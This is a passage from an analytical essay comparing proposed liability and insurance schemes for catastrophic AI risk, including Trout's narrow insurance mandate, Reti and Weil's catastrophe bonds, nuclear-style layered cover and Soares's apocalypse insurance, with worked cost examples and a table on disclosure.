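Using punitive damages to price extreme losses works only if there are near misses. Writing for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil concedes that liability copes badly with uninsurable risks that are unlikely to give any warning. A developer might also fix the small failures that get it sued and leave the large danger alone. Weil replies that the formula puts most of the punitive damages on injuries closely linked to the large danger, so a developer can't save much by fixing unrelated faults, such as arithmetic errors. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), Weil also proposes compulsory insurance, partly for developers who expect few near misses. But an insurer that expected none wouldn't include punitive damages in its premium.

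### A narrow insurance mandate

Trout would make the leading developers buy insurance against specific catastrophes. The argument starts from the fact that developers already take too little care for reasons unrelated to insurance, which Trout calls distortions. These include racing for market share, leaving safety research to rivals because everyone benefits whoever does it, expecting a government bailout, and being overconfident.

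Insurance then reduces care further through moral hazard, but increases it through the insurer's inspections, conditions and prices. Suppose a developer should spend $100 million a year on safety, but distortions cut this to $40 million. If moral hazard cuts another $15 million and the insurer's efforts add $50 million, spending rises to $75 million. If the insurer's efforts add only $10 million, spending falls to $35 million, and the developer would have been safer without insurance.

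Trout therefore looks for conditions under which insurers do the most to prevent losses. A monopoly has more reason to invest in safety research, because an insurer in a competitive market may pay for the research and then lose the safer client to a cheaper rival. Specialist insurers know the industry better. Mutuals, which their policyholders own, have the best record because members share the savings from preventing losses and put pressure on one another.

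A monopoly insurer could do harm under negligence law, though. Courts judge a developer partly by what its rivals do, so an insurer that covered all of them could reduce claims by keeping standards low across the industry. This is one reason Trout prefers strict liability, under which the insurer pays regardless of what is usual in the industry.

These considerations lead Trout to reject a broad mandate covering many developers and businesses that use AI, with limits of about $100 million.

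| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and users of AI | A few frontier developers |
| Harms covered | Many, including small and frequent ones | Specific catastrophes |
| Limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Many allowed | None for the main routes to catastrophe, such as biological weapons |
| Insuring through a captive | Allowed | Forbidden |

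Under the broad version, Trout expects insurers to exclude catastrophes wherever they can, spread their efforts thinly and wait for claims data. The largest developers would use captive insurers, which would do little to restrain them.

Insurers probably wouldn't sell policies as large as the narrow version needs. Trout wants the government to encourage developers to form a mutual, and to threaten to make the insurance industry set up a joint pool if the developers don't. Trout and colleagues also favour a mutual and don't expect ordinary insurers to provide most of the money.

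Suppose five developers each put $400 million into a mutual that provides $2 billion of cover. At the earlier 8 per cent cost of capital, each member pays $32 million a year, plus its share of expected claims. Insurers quoted Trout 6 to 10 per cent of the limit for smaller policies, and at those rates each developer would pay $120 million to $200 million a year for the same cover. Much of the saving comes from backing five policies with one fund, which would run out if two members caused disasters in the same year.

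The mutual would need to know how its members operate internally, but they could share their records with it privately. Trout suggests that developers also lend it engineers, as nuclear companies have done. Public disclosure would add little to what the mutual learned this way. But Weil, who also supports compulsory insurance, would require insurers to publish their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones, which would make some of this private information public.

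A serious weakness is that $2 billion of cover is still small. With a policy that size, the $40 million precaution from the earlier example reduces expected claims by only $12 million a year. The developer wouldn't take the precaution just to lower its premium, so the mutual would have to require it. The mutual could do so because, under a mandate, a developer couldn't legally operate without cover. But a developer's competitors would then help decide whether it could stay in business, and they might be too harsh on a newcomer or too lenient with one another. Trout's safeguards are a high credit rating for the insurer, which should discourage it from charging too little, and the threat of the joint pool.

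Leicht's worry that private oversight would leave the state without expertise applies here too. Trout accepts that this can happen but replies that private rules sometimes lead to public ones. For example, insurers lobbied the American government to require airbags.

### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond is a bond whose investors lose their money if a defined disaster happens. Insurers mainly use them for hurricanes and earthquakes. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose them for AI. (Reti runs a start-up that measures AI risk, so he could benefit from such a market.)

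The process would work like this:

1. A developer sets up a separate legal entity to issue the bond.
2. Investors buy the bond, and the entity keeps their money in safe assets.
3. The developer pays the investors a yearly coupon, which works like an insurance premium.
4. If a defined event called the trigger occurs, some or all of the investors' money goes towards the damage.
5. Otherwise, the investors get their money back when the bond ends.

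It is hard to choose what should trigger a bond's payout. Waiting for a court to award damages would be accurate but slow. Using a measurable event, such as a model gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, would be quick, but the payment might not match the harm. A bond could also pay out when AI losses across the industry passed a certain total, but a careless developer would then have less reason to improve. Reti and Weil suggest combining triggers, for instance by setting the money aside after a technical failure and paying it out once a court confirms liability.

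They estimate that five developers might each pay $10 million a year, enough to support $350 million to $500 million of cover in total. They think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

#### What a yield would reveal

Reti and Weil hope that trading would let investors form their own view of AI risk. Suppose a developer issues a $100 million bond and pays investors $12 million a year on top of what the safe assets earn. If investors wanted only to break even and would lose everything when the trigger occurred, the extra 12 per cent would imply a 12 per cent chance of the trigger occurring each year.

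But investors in catastrophe bonds want much more than to break even. Reti and Weil assume that the yield equals the expected loss plus a multiple of it:

*yield = expected loss × (1 + multiple)*

They put the multiple at 4 to 6 for AI, compared with roughly 2 to 5 for past catastrophe bonds, so the same 12 per cent yield could reflect very different risks.

| Multiple | Implied yearly chance of the trigger |
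|---|---|
| 0 | 12% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 5 | 2% |
| 11 | 1% |

The multiple pays investors for several things besides the chance of a disaster. They don't know the true odds, and they may suspect that the developer knows more than they do. The bond may be hard to sell. An AI disaster would probably also hit their shares, so they would lose money on both at once. Finally, the yield reflects the chance that the bond is triggered, which can differ from the chance of a disaster. If investors thought courts would blame the developer for only half of the disasters it caused, a 2 per cent chance of the trigger would mean a 4 per cent chance of a disaster.

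A change in the yield would be just as ambiguous. If it rose from 12 to 15 per cent after a new model came out, investors might have raised their estimate of the risk from 2 to 2.5 per cent, or they might have become more nervous about AI bonds in general. Comparing developers would be more useful. If two bonds had identical terms and one yielded 14 per cent while the other yielded 10, it would probably be because investors thought the first developer was more dangerous.

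Reti and Weil also want an independent index of each developer's safety to influence the coupon on its bond. The coupon would then partly reflect the index rather than investors' own opinion, which would show in whether they paid more or less than face value for the bond.

Trout and colleagues argue that investors would still know far less than the developer, so the bonds can't replace standards, audits and underwriting. Reti and Weil largely accept this, since their plan requires developers to publish risk figures and submit to outside audits. They add that a failure to sell the bonds would suggest the risk was higher than people had assumed. But it could equally mean that investors didn't understand the trigger.

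The effect on safety would be small at first. A developer paying $10 million a year could save at most $10 million by improving its score, which wouldn't pay for a $40 million precaution. The bonds are also expensive because they tie up a dollar of investors' money for every dollar of cover. They provide only about 0.5 per cent of cyber cover, according to Trout and colleagues.

### Layers of cover, with the government on top

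The Price-Anderson Act shows how an industry and a government can share a loss that ordinary insurers won't cover. It divides the cost of a nuclear accident into layers. The Congressional Research Service (2025) gives the amounts in the first two:

- The operator's own insurance pays the first $500 million.
- If that isn't enough, the owners of all 95 covered reactors pay equal shares, up to about $158 million for each reactor.

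The second layer comes to about $15 billion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can add a surcharge of up to 5 per cent, which brings the total to a little over $16 billion. Congress has promised to consider relief beyond that, but hasn't committed to a particular sum.

If an accident did $5 billion of damage, insurers would pay $500 million, and reactor owners would owe about $47 million per reactor to cover the rest. Every owner therefore has a financial reason to care how well the others run their plants.

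The average first-layer premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, or 0.22 per cent of the $500 million limit. Insurers quoted Trout 6 to 10 per cent for AI, which is about 27 to 45 times as much, though reactors have decades of claims history.

CSIS proposes an AI version with roughly $500 million of private cover, then an industry pool in the low tens of billions, with the federal government covering losses above both. It prefers this to the terrorism programme, which Trout and colleagues describe as a subsidy that may have encouraged carelessness. It also wants Congress to define in advance what counts as an AI catastrophe and who decides, and to collect loss data before committing any money.

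As CSIS suggests, the promise would cost the government nothing if no catastrophe occurred, but it would still be valuable to developers. If the government had a 0.1 per cent chance each year of having to pay $100 billion, a private insurer would charge at least $100 million a year for the same promise. Unless the government also charges for it, taxpayers bear part of the developers' risk for free.

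Supporters reply that the taxpayer carries that risk anyway, because no government could credibly refuse to help after a disaster. A formal scheme at least lets the government ask for something in return, and Trout and colleagues suggest fees, security requirements and transparency rules. They also suggest that the government give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of AI models, which no private underwriter could produce.

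#### Making developers pay for one another

Weil and others would adapt the second layer into shared residual liability. If a developer caused more harm than it could pay for, the other frontier developers would cover some or all of the rest. Suppose one of five developers does $50 billion of damage and can pay only $20 billion. If the other four split the remaining $30 billion equally, each owes $7.5 billion.

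The obvious objection is that careful companies would pay for a careless one's losses. The defence is that a disaster at one developer would damage the reputation of them all anyway, and that a direct bill would give them a stronger reason to police one another. To do this properly, they would need to know what their rivals were doing. A mutual could inspect each developer in confidence, but without one, developers would depend heavily on public reports.

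The cost would also be harder to spread than in nuclear power. To raise $15 billion from ten developers, each would have to pay $1.5 billion, almost ten times the maximum for a reactor. An AI disaster might reduce the value of every developer just when payment was due.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes copying another part of the nuclear system by making the developer's liability strict, exclusive and limited for events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. Under exclusive liability, victims can sue only the developer, so insurers don't need to cover several companies for the same accident. The limit would make the risk easier to insure, but someone else would have to bear any harm above it. For example, a pool of $16 billion would cover 0.16 per cent of a $10 trillion disaster.

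#### Charging for the risk in advance

Trout has also proposed that the government charge developers a fee for each large training run. The government would estimate the damage from various disasters and ask a panel of experts, including the developers, how likely each one was. If the panel estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster causing $10 trillion of harm, the fee could be $1 billion. That equals N in the clinical trial example, but the developer would pay it without waiting for a near miss.

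The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum to encourage honesty. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. Experts earn more if their answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. For instance, if 30 per cent of the experts put the risk above 1 in 1,000 but the group predicted that only 15 per cent would, those who gave that answer earn a bonus.

Developers would have a reason to understate the risk. Trout's solution is to ignore a developer's own answers when setting its fee, so that a low estimate would make training cheaper only for its rivals. Developers could also report how dangerous they thought a model was without revealing how it worked.

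### Asking insurers to cost AI disasters

Carpenter and colleagues want the American government to run an AI version of its yearly terrorism exercise. Officials would write a detailed account of an AI disaster, and insurers would estimate its cost. The terrorism exercise involves many more insurers than private ones do. Lloyd's of London drew on 57 underwriting firms for its scenarios in 2023, while official estimates suggest that more than 700 insurers took part in the American exercise in 2017.

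Public disclosure by developers would help officials write realistic accounts. A compulsory exercise would also give insurers a reason to ask which models their clients use.

The main doubt is whether anyone can describe an AI catastrophe well enough to estimate its losses, since one failure might set off others around the world. Carpenter and colleagues reply that an unfamiliar cause may still produce familiar damage. An epidemic that a terrorist starts with a model's help would fill hospitals and close businesses like any other epidemic. They also point out that in late 2001 many people thought terrorism was uninsurable, and that estimating the losses is cheap enough to try.

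Exclusions create a more practical problem, because an insurer that had excluded AI from all its policies could truthfully report zero losses from a disaster that ruined many of its clients. An AI exercise would therefore have to include clients' losses as well as insurers' payouts.

Insurers would also need a probability to turn the results into a premium. Suppose they estimate that a particular disaster would cost $60 billion, and a catastrophe bond with the same trigger yields 12 per cent. Depending on the multiple, the expected loss could be between $600 million and $7.2 billion a year. The exercise would give the first reasonable estimate of the damage, but most of the uncertainty would remain.

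### Paying everyone in advance

*Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI* (Soares, 2023) proposes the most radical scheme. Insurance normally pays after a disaster, which is useless if nobody survives. Soares therefore argues that developers should pay in advance, compensating everyone they put at risk in proportion to the danger, and that developers who can't afford this have no right to take the risk.

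The argument is meant to appeal to strict libertarians, who believe that people may do as they like unless they harm others without consent. Soares compares AI to aeroplanes, which could crash on the people below. A libertarian might say that airlines owe those people a very small payment, and that this would encourage airlines to buy safer planes. On this view, taking large risks with other people's lives without being able to pay for them is a kind of theft.

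In the comments on *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI*, one reader estimated what the insurance would cost. The reader took forecasters' 0.38 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse before 2100, valued the world at 20 years of economic output, and spread the payments over 77 years. The result was about $100 billion a year, or roughly $12 for each person on Earth, which would make the scheme an expensive tax. Amodei puts the chance at 10 to 25 per cent. Even the lower figure, spread over 20 years, comes to about $10 trillion a year, or a tenth of the world's output, which would amount to a ban.

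The price therefore depends on who sets the probability. Soares suggests large prediction markets, but nobody could collect on a winning bet on human extinction. Another commenter, who sympathises with libertarians, objected that a lawmaker with the power to charge for expected harm could use it against all kinds of harmless activity. Others pointed out that some people wouldn't accept any sum for a serious risk of death, so a single refusal could stop the project.

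Soares agrees that the idea is underspecified and presents it as a point of principle rather than a workable policy. In practice, Soares wants governments to shut down advanced AI development until people know how to do it safely.

### Which schemes need disclosure and which would produce it

| Scheme | Does it depend on public disclosure? | What it would bring out |
|---|---|---|
| Punitive damages | Partly, because courts can also demand private records | Evidence about the larger danger, if the case reaches trial |
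| Narrow mandate with a mutual | No | Little, unless the law makes the insurer publish its assessments |
| Catastrophe bonds | Yes | Audited risk figures and a market yield |
| Government backstop | Not for the government, which can demand records | Whatever the government requires in return |
| Shared residual liability | Yes, unless a mutual inspects the developers | Developers' complaints about careless rivals |
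| Government fee set by survey | Partly, because the outside experts need evidence | Developers' and experts' estimates of the risk |
| Scenario exercises | Only for writing the scenarios | Estimates of damage and of how many businesses depend on one model |
| Apocalypse insurance | Yes | A public estimate of the chance of extinction, if anyone could produce a credible one |

Of these schemes, catastrophe bonds depend most on public disclosure, because a developer can't give confidential briefings to everyone who might trade them. They would also do the most to encourage disclosure, since investors who can't assess the risk will demand a higher yield. A mutual insurer would probably learn more than bond investors, but it might not make any of that information public.

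Scenario exercises are the only scheme here that would produce figures for the size of losses and the number of businesses that depend on each model. Developers' own reports contain almost none of these figures. Insurers would supply them, so the exercises could start before developers disclosed more than they do now.

Punitive damages could make developers less candid. If a developer wrote down a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, a future jury could use that estimate as its value for N. Weil's test also covers what the developer should have known, so declining to estimate the risk wouldn't be a complete defence. But the victims' lawyers would then have to prove the number themselves, and a developer that feared a $10 billion award might decline for that reason.
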